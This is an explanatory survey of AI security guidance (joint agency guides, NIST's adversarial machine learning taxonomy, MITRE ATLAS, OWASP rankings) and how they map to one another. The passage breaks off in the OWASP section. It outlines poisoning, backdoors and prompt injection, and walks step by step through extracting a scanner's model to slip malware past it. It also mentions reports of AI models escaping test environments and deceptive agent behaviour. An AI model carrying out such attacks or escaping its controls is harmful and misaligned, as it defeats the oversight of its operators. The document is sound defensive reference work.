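# Overlapping AI Security Guidance, Standards and Threat Taxonomies, and the Crosswalks Between Them

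## Who publishes guidance on securing AI, and what kinds are there?

AI security guidance is published advice on how attackers can subvert AI systems and how the organizations that build or run those systems can protect them. Its publishers include government cyber agencies, national and international standards bodies, a nonprofit research company and a volunteer project on software security. None of them has authority over the others, and their documents cover much of the same material in different words. Some publishers therefore also issue crosswalks, which are tables or datasets that match elements of one document to elements of another.

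Four government bodies come up often in this subject: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The terms "control" and "framework" also come up often. A control is a measure an organization takes to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as an access restriction or a log. A framework is a published structure of outcomes, risks or controls that an organization uses to organize its security work.

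### What it means to attack an AI system

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows. A machine learning model derives its rules from data, so an attacker who can change the data can change the system's logic, as NSA and its partners point out in *AI Data Security* (2025). Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defenses against them, although some agencies use the term for the attacks themselves. Four attacks come up in almost every document:

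- Evasion means altering an input so that the model misjudges it: a malware author changes a few bytes of a malicious file, and an AI virus scanner passes it as harmless.
- Poisoning means tampering with training data or a model so that it later behaves as the attacker wants: someone buys a lapsed web domain to which a public image dataset still links, and puts doctored pictures there for the next developer to download.
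- Model theft means copying a model without permission: a competitor sends a paid AI service many thousands of queries and trains an imitation on the answers.
- Prompt injection means feeding a language model text that makes it follow the attacker's instructions: a phishing email carries a hidden command, and the assistant that reads the inbox downloads malware.

The email example is an indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives in content the model reads and not from the person using it.

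NSA and its partners estimate that an attacker could control enough of a link-based dataset to poison it for roughly $1,000, and for as little as $60 in the case of COYO-700M, a public collection of captioned web images. They recommend an old defense in which the dataset's curator attaches a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint, to each item, and anyone who downloads an item whose hash has changed discards it. This works only where a trusted original exists. A developer who newly crawls the open web has nothing to compare against, so the agencies offer only weaker measures for that case, such as trusting a captioned image only if it appears on many unrelated sites.

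Other attacks involve no AI technique. A thief who breaks into a server can copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, just as they could copy a customer database. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) therefore says that the security requirements of any IT environment also apply to AI, and recommends making one person responsible for both AI security and the organization's overall cybersecurity.

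The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) illustrates the same point with a hypothetical scenario about agents, AI systems that plan and act through software tools. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's permissions, rewrites contracts and approves payments, all of which appear in the logs as the actions of a trusted agent. Narrower permissions would contain most of the damage, and security teams were narrowing permissions long before they used agents.

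Ordinary controls do not cover every AI risk. The Australian centre and its partners expect input filtering to only partly mitigate common risks to language models. They still advise organizations to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems and AI risks are becoming harder to separate from other cybersecurity risks. That advice is in some tension with the growing number of documents devoted to AI alone.

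### Four kinds of document

The documents are easiest to sort by the question each one answers.

Threat taxonomies classify the ways a system can be attacked. The two best known are NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning and ATLAS, a knowledge base of attackers' methods from MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the government.

Risk lists help readers decide what to fix first. OWASP, a volunteer organization for software security, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models and another for agents.

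Control standards set out what an organization should do. They include ISO/IEC 27090, from the two main international standards bodies, and the baseline requirements for AI models and systems from ETSI, a European standards body. They also include general catalogs such as NIST's SP 800-53, which lists security and privacy controls for all kinds of information systems. NSA and its partners refer readers to SP 800-53 in the 2025 data guide.

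Agency guides answer "what does a government advise?" They are usually shorter than standards, and they borrow freely from all the other kinds.

These categories are rough. OWASP lists mitigations alongside its risks, NIST discusses defenses as well as attacks, and the agencies' 2026 guide on agents sorts risks into five groups of its own, which is effectively a small taxonomy. Much of the overlap between publishers arises because a document written for one purpose also covers a related one.

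| Document | Publisher | Main audience | Unit of description | How it changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning taxonomy | NIST | Developers, evaluators, policy staff | Class of attack | New editions of a report | Voluntary |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Security analysts, attack testers | Attacker technique | Releases of an online database | Voluntary |
| Top ten lists | OWASP volunteers | Application developers | Ranked risk | New dated lists | Voluntary |
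| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | Organizations building or using AI | Threat, with advice on treating it | Committee revision | Voluntary |
| Baseline requirements for AI | ETSI | Developers and operators of AI systems | Requirement | Committee revision | Voluntary |
| SP 800-53 | NIST | Security staff, first of all in US agencies | Control | Numbered revisions | Binding on US federal systems, voluntary elsewhere |
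| Joint agency guides | National cyber agencies | Differs by guide | Recommended practice | New guides that build on older ones | Advice without legal force |

"Voluntary" means that the publisher cannot require anyone to follow the document. But a customer can write any of these documents into a contract, and a legislator can refer to one in a law, either of which leaves a supplier little choice.

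### The joint guides, 2023 to 2026

One agency typically leads the drafting of a joint guide, and others add their names and seals. Five such guides contain the main government advice.

The first is NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published on November 27, 2023. NCSC led the work with CISA, and 21 other agencies and ministries also signed. According to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the signers came from 18 countries. They included every G7 member as well as Chile, Israel, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea, but not China. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies contributed. CISA (2023) presented the guidelines as a complement to the US voluntary commitments on AI safety and security.

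The guidelines address providers, the organizations that develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service, whether they build it from scratch or on top of someone else's model. They cover only machine learning, not rule-based AI. The advice follows four stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The agencies say the provider of a component should be responsible for security further down the supply chain, because users seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks of a component they did not build. They also say the provider should warn users of any risk it cannot remove.

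Much of the content was already familiar in 2023. The 23 agencies that put their names to the guidelines say they aligned them closely with NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, NCSC's existing advice on software development, and the "secure by design" principles that CISA, NCSC and others had issued for software makers. The guidelines also refer readers to NCSC's earlier *Principles for the security of machine learning* for detail. The AI-specific material includes controls on the interface through which outsiders query a model, and advice to treat an imported model as untrusted code. The guidelines point readers to ATLAS and a draft of NIST's taxonomy for the threats themselves. The reading list's entry for NIST's draft repeats, word for word, the description of an ISO standard on the life cycle of AI systems, evidently a minor copying error.

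*Deploying AI Systems Securely* followed in April 2024. NSA wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These countries and the United States form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, a smaller group than the signers of the 2023 guidelines. The guide expands on the deployment and operation stages of those guidelines and refers readers to them for design and development. It also includes measures from an earlier Australian publication, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*. It is for a narrower audience of organizations that run externally developed AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially in high-threat settings. It does not cover organizations that only use an AI service run by another company. It gives more attention to protecting model weights than the 2023 guidelines do, and advises isolating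 them in a separate enclave and requiring two people for access.

The 2024 guide also contains something close to a crosswalk, because many of its recommendations carry the code of a matching Cybersecurity Performance Goal. CISA and NIST maintain these goals, which are minimum practices they recommend to every organization. The match is sometimes loose. For example, the advice to run models inside a sealed-off software environment carries the code 2.E, which is the goal of separating ordinary user accounts from privileged ones. Both measures limit what an intruder can reach, but an organization can separate its accounts without sealing off its models.

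*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025, narrows the subject again, to data. The signers are the same as in 2024, without Canada. NSA and its partners say it builds on the deployment guide, and it covers three topics in more depth: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, the gradual divergence of real-world inputs from a model's training data. Several of the ten general practices (encryption, access control, digital signatures, secure storage and deletion) would suit almost any database. The material on poisoning public datasets is new to the series. Drift, which involves no attacker, gets its own section after only brief mentions in the earlier guides' advice on monitoring. The agencies suggest that slow change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. That is a reasonable first guess, though a patient attacker could poison a system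 slowly, and the agencies concede that subtle edits are harder to catch. The guide also replaces the four life cycle stages of 2023 with six from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so readers who organized their work around the first guide have to map it to the new stages.

Guidance on agents came a year later. NSA (2026) announced on April 30, 2026 that it was releasing *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the Australian Cyber Security Centre, and CISA (2026) published its own notice on May 1. Canada returned as a signer, New Zealand and the United Kingdom signed again, and the FBI did not sign. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), calls the document the first Five Eyes cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents.

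The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

- excessive or stolen privileges
- insecure design and configuration
- unexpected or manipulated behavior
- failures that spread through connected components
- difficulty in tracing who or what caused an action

The recommendations then return to a four-stage order close to that of 2023 (design, develop, deploy, operate). They repeat the earlier guides' advice on least privilege, supply chain checks, logging and incident plans. Newer recommendations include giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and blocking agents from changing their own permissions. The most restrictive advice is in the introduction, where the agencies tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

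This guide also shows how the agencies rely on the other kinds of document. For threat modeling, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell readers to use up-to-date taxonomies and name OWASP and ATLAS as examples. Later they warn that OWASP's list for language models and ATLAS focus on weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP's separate list for agents appears only in the further reading, so a reader who stops at the first instruction could pick the less suitable list.

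The fifth document is NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). US federal documents now use "super intelligence" to mean AI. NIST's AI center, NSA and CISA wrote it without foreign agencies. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, for incidents in which an AI system does not act as its operator intended or authorized. The agencies draw on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and its incident response advice, and they mark the corresponding framework elements throughout. They issued the document in October, after several AI companies reported over the summer that models had escaped from test environments, as Johnson (2026) recounts in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

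It covers incidents caused by the AI system itself, whereas the earlier guides deal mostly with outsiders who attack the system. The 2026 guide on agents had already covered part of this subject in a section on deceptive and unintended behavior. A threat taxonomy organized around attackers has no obvious place for such incidents.

### Which agency does what

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. Its AI center, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. The center helps develop guidelines and voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could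 threaten national security.

NSA is an intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, promotes the secure development and adoption of AI in "national security systems" and in the companies that supply the military. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water, mostly by advising the owners.

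NCSC combines roles that are separate in the United States. Like NSA's center, it is part of a signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, but it advises everyone from sole traders to large companies and the public sector. The Australian Cyber Security Centre has a similar position within the Australian Signals Directorate. The UK government has also issued a separate code of practice for the cyber security of AI.

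In the United States, NIST nominally handles standards, NSA defense and CISA infrastructure, but NIST and NSA overlap on best practices and evaluation methods. NIST's center has a mandate to develop both, and the Department of War describes NSA's center as the agency's focal point for both, as well as for risk frameworks. The two centers serve different groups, but a company that sells the same AI model to banks and to the military belongs to both groups. If it also runs critical infrastructure, it has CISA's advice to consider too.

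Joint guides partly remedy this, since one text can serve several constituencies, but each agency still presents the text to its own. The 2024 deployment guide covers any organization running an externally built system in the settings it describes, yet NSA (2024) introduced it as support for owners of national security systems and for defense companies. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommended the data guide to those same groups, as well as to federal agencies and critical infrastructure. NSA (2026) encouraged all organizations using AI to adopt the October 2026 practices, a far larger group than the developers and evaluators the document mainly addresses. Someone who learns of a guide from an agency's announcement may well misjudge whether it applies to them.

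The division of work is also shifting. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, civil society groups and critical infrastructure organizations. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in it, although advising critical infrastructure is central to CISA's mission. Less than two weeks later, CISA co-authored the key practices.

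## How do NIST and MITRE classify attacks on AI systems?

The agencies' guides mostly leave detailed descriptions of attacks to NIST and MITRE, which cover many of the same attacks but classify them differently. For example, an attempt to get malware past an AI virus scanner falls under a single class in NIST's taxonomy but is described as a series of steps in MITRE's ATLAS.

### The five dimensions of NIST's taxonomy

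NIST published the latest final edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025), in March 2025. The taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by five properties: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities, and knowledge of the system. It is intended to give machine learning researchers and security staff a common vocabulary, because terms differ noticeably between professional communities.

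Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform, such as a break-in to a server, to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. They also exclude failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy. They do not advise on how much risk an organization should accept, because that depends on what it uses the system for.

NIST's taxonomy first divides attacks by the type of AI system they target. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as a virus scanner or a credit-scoring model does. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. Each type has its own chapter because the attacks differ. For example, prompt injection doesn't work on a scanner that only returns a verdict, because the scanner doesn't follow instructions. A language model that sorts customer complaints into categories is harder to place. Vassilev and colleagues mention that generative models can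 do this kind of predictive work, and whoever runs such a system would need both chapters.

For predictive AI, the stage is either training or deployment. During training, an attacker might control some of the data, its labels, the model's parameters or the code, and each of these allows some form of poisoning. After deployment, the attacker can alter the model's inputs (evasion) or learn something from its outputs (privacy attacks). The stage is when the attacker acts, even if the damage appears much later, as it may when a model poisoned in training causes no trouble until customers start to use it.

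NIST borrows the attacker's goals from general computer security, with one change of name:

- An availability attack keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service.
- An integrity attack makes the system produce the results that the attacker wants.
- A privacy attack leaks restricted information, either about the training data or about the model itself.

Security specialists usually call this last property confidentiality, but Vassilev and colleagues kept "privacy" because researchers in adversarial machine learning tend to use it for leaks of both data and models. Stealing a company's model therefore counts as a privacy attack even if it exposes nobody's personal data.

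For generative AI, a further goal is misuse, in which the attacker gets around a developer's protections against harmful uses. The index also has a heading for supply chain attacks, which fits awkwardly with the others because it describes the attacker's route into a system more than their goal.

For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

- Training data control: the attacker can insert or change training examples.
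- Model control: the attacker can change the model's parameters, for instance by sending malicious updates in federated learning, where many participants train one model together.
- Testing data control: the attacker can alter the inputs that the deployed model receives.
- Label limit: the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels.
- Source code control: the attacker can modify the learning algorithm or a software library that it uses.
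- Query access: the attacker can submit inputs and see the answers, as any customer of an online service can.

"Label limit" is a restriction on the attacker, listed because it separates attacks that need a dishonest labeler from attacks that work even when an honest person labels every example.

The last property is the attacker's knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. Attackers seldom know this much, but assuming they do lets a developer test a defense against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the same interface as everyone else. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might know a model's architecture but not its parameters. The chapter on generative AI has sections on stages, goals and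 capabilities but none on knowledge, so the full scheme applies most clearly to predictive systems.

### The attack classes

The 2025 edition indexes its attack classes first by type of system and then by goal. Each entry's full identifier starts with "NISTAML", as in NISTAML.022 for evasion.

| Heading | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (.01) | Model poisoning (.011), clean-label poisoning (.012), data poisoning (.013), energy-latency (.014) | Data poisoning (.013), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018) |
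| Integrity (.02) | Clean-label poisoning (.012), clean-label backdoor (.021), evasion (.022), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), black-box evasion (.025), model poisoning (.026) | Data poisoning (.013), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), misaligned outputs (.027) |
| Privacy (.03) | Model extraction (.031), reconstruction (.032), membership inference (.033), property inference (.034) | Indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), backdoor poisoning (.023), membership inference (.033), prompt extraction (.035), leaking information from user interactions (.036), training data attacks (.037), data extraction (.038), compromising connected resources (.039) |
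| Misuse (.04) | None | Prompt injection (.018) |
| Supply chain (.05) | Model poisoning (.051) | Model poisoning (.051) |

Much of the detail on predictive AI concerns poisoning. Availability poisoning is meant to make the model fail for everyone. Targeted poisoning changes the results for only a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to react to a hidden pattern. Suppose an attacker puts a rare byte sequence into many harmless programs that a malware scanner's developer is likely to collect. The developer correctly labels them harmless, the scanner learns to associate the sequence with safe files, and the attacker later adds it to malware. This is a clean-label backdoor because the attacker never changed the labels.

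The privacy attack classes for predictive AI differ in what they reveal. Reconstruction recovers the content of training data. Membership inference reveals only whether a particular record was in the training set, but that can be serious. If a hospital trained a model solely on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was included also learns the diagnosis. Property inference reveals something about the training data as a whole. Model extraction reveals information about the model and appears only in the predictive half of the index.

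Energy-latency attacks use inputs that increase a model's energy use or response time. They require only query access, so anyone who can use a service can try one.

### One attack, from top to bottom

In NIST's taxonomy, a malware author who tries to get a file past a scanner running on a security company's servers is attempting black-box evasion (NISTAML.025). The scanner is a predictive system, and the attack happens at the deployment stage because the scanner is already in use. The goal is an integrity violation, because the attacker wants a wrong verdict and isn't trying to stop the service or learn confidential information. The attacker's capability is query access, since anyone may upload a file and see the result. The attack is black-box because the attacker knows nothing else about the model.

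Changing one answer can change the class. If the malware author had obtained a full copy of the model, the attack would be white-box evasion, which has its own section in the text but only the general evasion identifier, .022. If the malware author had planted a byte sequence in the training files and then used it in the malware, it would be a backdoor attack. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and later inputs. Outsourcing training still carries this risk, because a contractor who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor.

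The text on each major class also covers mitigations and their limits. The machine learning algorithms in wide use lack security proofs like those that cryptographers have for some of their methods under stated conditions. Developers therefore adopt most defenses because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. An organization that has applied every mitigation for NISTAML.025 can't know how much it has reduced the risk.

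### What the identifiers can and cannot do

NIST introduced the index in 2025 as a way to define attacks and find them in the text at a fine level of detail. Other documents can also cite its identifiers to specify which attacks they mean. For example, a test report can state resistance to NISTAML.025, a class defined in the NIST document, rather than to "adversarial attacks" in general.

The numbering is not a strict tree. The index has 36 entries below its main headings but only 23 different identifiers, because many classes appear in several places. Prompt injection is numbered .018, which places it under availability, but it also appears under integrity, privacy and misuse. A crosswalk that cites only .018 does not show whether the attacker wants to disable an assistant, manipulate its answers, read a user's files or obtain forbidden instructions. These goals may call for different controls,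 so a careful mapping would also cite the goal.

Model poisoning has the opposite problem, with three identifiers: .011 for availability, .026 for integrity and .051 for the supply chain. Someone searching the index for one code would miss the other two. Black-box evasion is a special case of evasion but is listed at the same level. The attacker's capabilities and knowledge have no identifiers, so a crosswalk can refer to them only in words.

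Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompting" in their chapter headings for what the index apparently lists as plain "prompt injection", and they treat the indirect form separately. If another publisher uses "prompt injection" for both forms, that term corresponds to .018 and .015 together.

The privacy group already uses every final digit from 1 to 9, so NIST would need a longer number or a different scheme to add another privacy attack of its own to that group.

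In June 2025, NIST reported on its website an error on the page of the 2025 edition where the index begins, to be fixed in a future update or revision. Readers may want to check for corrections before copying the index. NIST had already replaced the file once, in April 2025, to correct the authors' affiliations and improve the figure descriptions, so copies of the "March 2025" edition may differ slightly.

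### From the first draft to the November 2026 draft

NIST's center for applied cybersecurity, the NCCoE, released an early version of the taxonomy as draft report NISTIR 8269. NIST posted a new draft under the present title on March 8, 2023 and took comments until the end of September (Mitchell, 2023, *NIST opens lengthy comment period on developing AI security-related taxonomy and terminology*). It published a finished edition in January 2024. For the March 2025 edition, NIST updated and restructured the material on generative AI to reflect how businesses were using it.

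On November 9, 2026, NIST released a draft successor, SP 2400-102e2026, and is taking comments until December 18. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents and the corresponding mitigations. This is a considerable change of emphasis from the 2025 edition, where the section on agent security takes up less than a page, although indirect prompt injection, one of the main ways to attack an agent, has a longer section.

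The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) still arranges attacks by machine learning method, life cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Five of the 2025 edition's six authors worked on it. The draft adds a second index for attacks on agents alongside the general one. An attack such as indirect prompt injection could reasonably belong in both, so crosswalk makers will have to decide whether to cite one entry or two.

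The series number has also changed. The earlier editions belonged to the AI 100-2 series of AI reports, which NIST now calls historical, and the successor belongs to a new group of NIST Special Publications. A contract or policy that cites AI 100-2e2025 will still refer to the older text until someone amends it.

For crosswalks, the stability of the identifiers matters more than the report's new series number. NIST introduced the identifiers only in 2025, so the draft is the first new edition that could change them. The prefix "NISTAML" does not contain the series number, so the new number alone is no reason to renumber the attacks. But NIST did not state in the bulletin announcing the draft whether the 2025 identifiers carry over. Before switching editions, anyone who maintains a crosswalk should compare both the indexes and the definitions entry by entry, because NIST could keep a code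 and broaden what it covers. Until the comment period closes, users can ask NIST to publish a list of changes.

### How MITRE builds ATLAS

ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is modeled on ATT&CK, an older MITRE database of how intruders break into computer networks and what they do once inside. Security teams use ATT&CK to label alerts and plan tests. MITRE gave ATLAS the same basic parts so these teams could handle attacks on AI in a familiar way.

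A tactic is an attacker's goal at one point in an operation, and a technique is a way to achieve it. For example, gathering information about a target is a tactic, and reading the target's published research is one technique for it. Some techniques have narrower variants called sub-techniques. MITRE displays tactics and techniques in a matrix, and adds mitigations and case studies.

An item's identifier shows its type. Techniques have codes such as AML.T0043, sub-techniques add a suffix, as in AML.T0008.003, and case studies have codes such as AML.CS0014. "AML" stands for adversarial machine learning, as it does in NIST's "NISTAML", but the two numbering systems are unrelated.

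MITRE publishes all of this both as a website and as a single structured data file. According to MITRE's description of the data, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the file comes with formal rules for its format, which the website uses to check uploaded case studies. The data is also available in formats that ATT&CK's tools can read. This makes ATLAS much easier to use in an automated crosswalk than a NIST report, whose index someone first has to extract by hand.

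Case studies tie the techniques to particular attacks by dividing each attack into procedure steps. Since October 2021, the page for a technique has shown examples drawn from those steps, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release note. Readers can therefore look up the techniques used in an attack or the attacks that used a technique. MITRE added two case studies in that release, "Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps" and "Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks".

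### The virus scanner as a sequence of steps

ATLAS's technique entries refer to one another, which makes it possible to follow an operation from one to the next. The entry on replicating a private model, as MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, reproduces it, connects several techniques into a chain. Applied to the hypothetical malware author and the virus scanner, the chain looks like this:

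1. The author gets access to the interface through which customers submit files. ATLAS has a technique for this kind of access, AML.T0040.
2. The author submits a large number of files and records the verdict on each.
3. The author uses those verdicts as labels to train a separate model, which learns to imitate the scanner. This is the replication step itself.
4. The author alters a malicious file until the imitation accepts it. The corresponding technique is crafting adversarial data, AML.T0043.
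5. The author submits the altered file to the real scanner. If the imitation is close enough, the scanner accepts the file too.

The order of the steps helps a defender decide where to intervene. The third and fourth steps take place on the author's own computers, where the security company has no logs. The company can observe only the queries at the beginning and the altered file at the end. Its best chance to intervene is probably at the second step, where it can limit how many files one customer submits or look for unusual patterns of use. A defender could work this out from the label "black-box evasion" alone, but the sequence makes it much more obvious.

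ATLAS is a catalog of possible steps, and an attack does not have to use every tactic. An attacker may skip the imitation model and try variations on the real scanner, or may already have a suitable model from elsewhere.

### Versions and counts

ATLAS started in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE developed with Microsoft and other contributors, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a reference page by the training company CyberDefenders. MITRE relaunched it under its present name in June 2021. It then had 16 tactics, and MITRE's release note *June 2021* (2021) states that 14 of them, along with several techniques, came from ATT&CK. The other two covered gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. MITRE therefore assumed that people who attack AI have mostly the same aims as other intruders.

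ATLAS has since grown considerably. The table's November 2025 counts come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI that cites MITRE's changelog.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0, June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 13 | MITRE |
| 2.2.0, October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 15 | MITRE |
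| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 | MITRE |
| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 | Vectra AI |

The figures for September 2025 come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). They show that the number of tactics changed between the first and last rows, although both list 16. A crosswalk that covered every technique in September 2025 would have been out of date by November, with at least 18 techniques missing. That autumn, MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, on techniques for attacking them.

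The newest ATLAS release that CyberDefenders lists is 2026.05, dated May 27, 2026, with 16 tactics. The version number reflects a move to monthly releases, which Cunningham and Dotter (2026) reported in early May in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, so there are probably several later releases by now.

EC-Council, a company that certifies security professionals, gives higher counts for ATLAS of 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies, but does not name the release. The 170 almost certainly includes sub-techniques. Release 5.1.0 had 140 techniques and sub-techniques combined, and a rise from 140 to 170 is plausible. A rise from 84 techniques to 170 would be hard to reconcile with Cunningham and Dotter's report, in which a whole phase of work on ATLAS added just over 45 techniques and sub-techniques. It helps to check what a figure includes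 before comparing the size of ATLAS with that of another document.

That phase of work was part of Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense began in 2024. Sixteen organizations contributed, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Siemens and HCA Healthcare. They also helped produce more than 20 case studies and a first "rapid response" report, which MITRE intends as a model for analyzing new incidents quickly. To turn entries into tests, the project team wrote code that simulates prompt injection against an organization's chatbot, and it plans to connect that code to Caldera, MITRE's tool for simulating attacks.

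Large companies with security teams can report incidents that academic researchers never see. But many of the contributors are banks and technology suppliers, so problems at small firms or at public agencies in poorer countries are less likely to reach ATLAS this way.

### ATT&CK now covers some of the same attacks

MITRE originally covered attacks on AI in ATLAS and attacks on conventional systems in ATT&CK. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, released on October 13, 2026, adds techniques that target AI and techniques that use AI as a tool. Mimura (2026), in a Japanese news report on the release, lists prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents among the additions.

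MITRE therefore now describes prompt injection in two databases, ATLAS and ATT&CK. This helps security teams that already use ATT&CK, because they will see the attack in their normal updates and can label it without adopting ATLAS. But a crosswalk that refers to "MITRE's technique for prompt injection" is now ambiguous, and someone has to keep the two entries consistent. MITRE describes the techniques in ATLAS as potentially complementary to those in ATT&CK, which allows for overlap.

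ATT&CK and ATLAS differ a good deal in scale and evidence. The part of ATT&CK that covers organizations' networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and it documents 178 attacker groups and 57 campaigns. ATLAS has case studies but no separate records for attacker groups. A bank can therefore use ATT&CK to look up which techniques are typical of groups that steal from banks, but it can't yet do the same for attacks on AI using ATLAS alone.

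One of the new ATT&CK campaigns is a breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which the attacker used AI. ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy mainly cover attacks on AI systems, so a reader who wants to know how criminals use AI against ordinary systems needs ATT&CK.

### Properties and steps

The virus scanner example shows why NIST's taxonomy can't be converted into ATLAS by matching names. ATLAS describes the attack as a sequence of at least three techniques: access, replication and the crafting of adversarial data. NIST's taxonomy divides it into two attack classes, model extraction (.031) when the malware author copies the scanner's behavior and black-box evasion (.025) when the altered file gets through. NIST files the first under privacy and the second under integrity, although the malware author copied the model only to get the file past the scanner.

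NIST's arrangement is useful to people who build or test models. A developer's statement that a scanner resists evasion means little unless it specifies what the attacker knew and could do. A scanner may resist an attacker who can only submit files but fail immediately against one who has a copy of the model. Using the five properties requires the tester to state these assumptions. ATLAS is more useful to an analyst who has just noticed 40,000 uploads from one account and wants to know what might come next.

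ATLAS also covers the conventional parts of an attack that NIST leaves to other taxonomies, such as a break-in to copy a model's weights. MITRE imported tactics from ATT&CK that cover these steps.

The evidence behind the documents also differs, though less than people sometimes suggest. Vassilev and colleagues drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. They counted more than 11,000 papers posted to one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, and did not try to cover them all. Their chapter on predictive AI runs to about 30 pages, with about one page each on evasion and poisoning "in the real world". The taxonomy can include a class of attack because researchers have studied it thoroughly, even if no criminal has ever tried it.

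ATLAS is closer to practice, but it also includes techniques from research. CyberDefenders notes that each technique is based on published research or a documented incident. In 2025 MITRE added a "maturity" field that records the strength of the evidence. Its levels include "feasible", for techniques that have worked in a research or academic setting, and "demonstrated". EC-Council therefore overstates the evidence when it describes all 170 entries as techniques "used by attackers". MITRE has since added a maturity filter to the website, and a security team with a limited budget should probably use it rather than treat every cell of the matrix as a current threat.

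## How do OWASP and ISO/IEC present the threats?

OWASP publishes rankings of threats to help developers decide which to deal with first, whereas NIST and MITRE describe attacks without ranking them. The new standard ISO/IEC 27090 covers the threats one at a time, with about a page of advice on each.

### How OWASP makes a Top 10

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit foundation. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models (LLMs), such as chatbots and writing assistants. The first edition appeared in 2023. For the 2025 edition, contributors brainstormed entries, voted on them and refined them through feedback, according to OWASP's press release.

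The current edition is the third. OWASP (2026) dates it August 3, 2026, on its website, one day earlier than Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that hundreds of experts had contributed and that readers had downloaded the list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours. It also reported that the project has over 30,000 members, but that figure counts LinkedIn members, not contributors to the list.

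For 2026, OWASP checked the vote against incident records for the first time. The project collected 7,714 incidents involving language models from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells application security tools. The vote counts for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter.

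Two risks ranked very differently in the practitioner vote and the incident record. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation was near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents. In the published list, prompt injection is first and misinformation is seventh.

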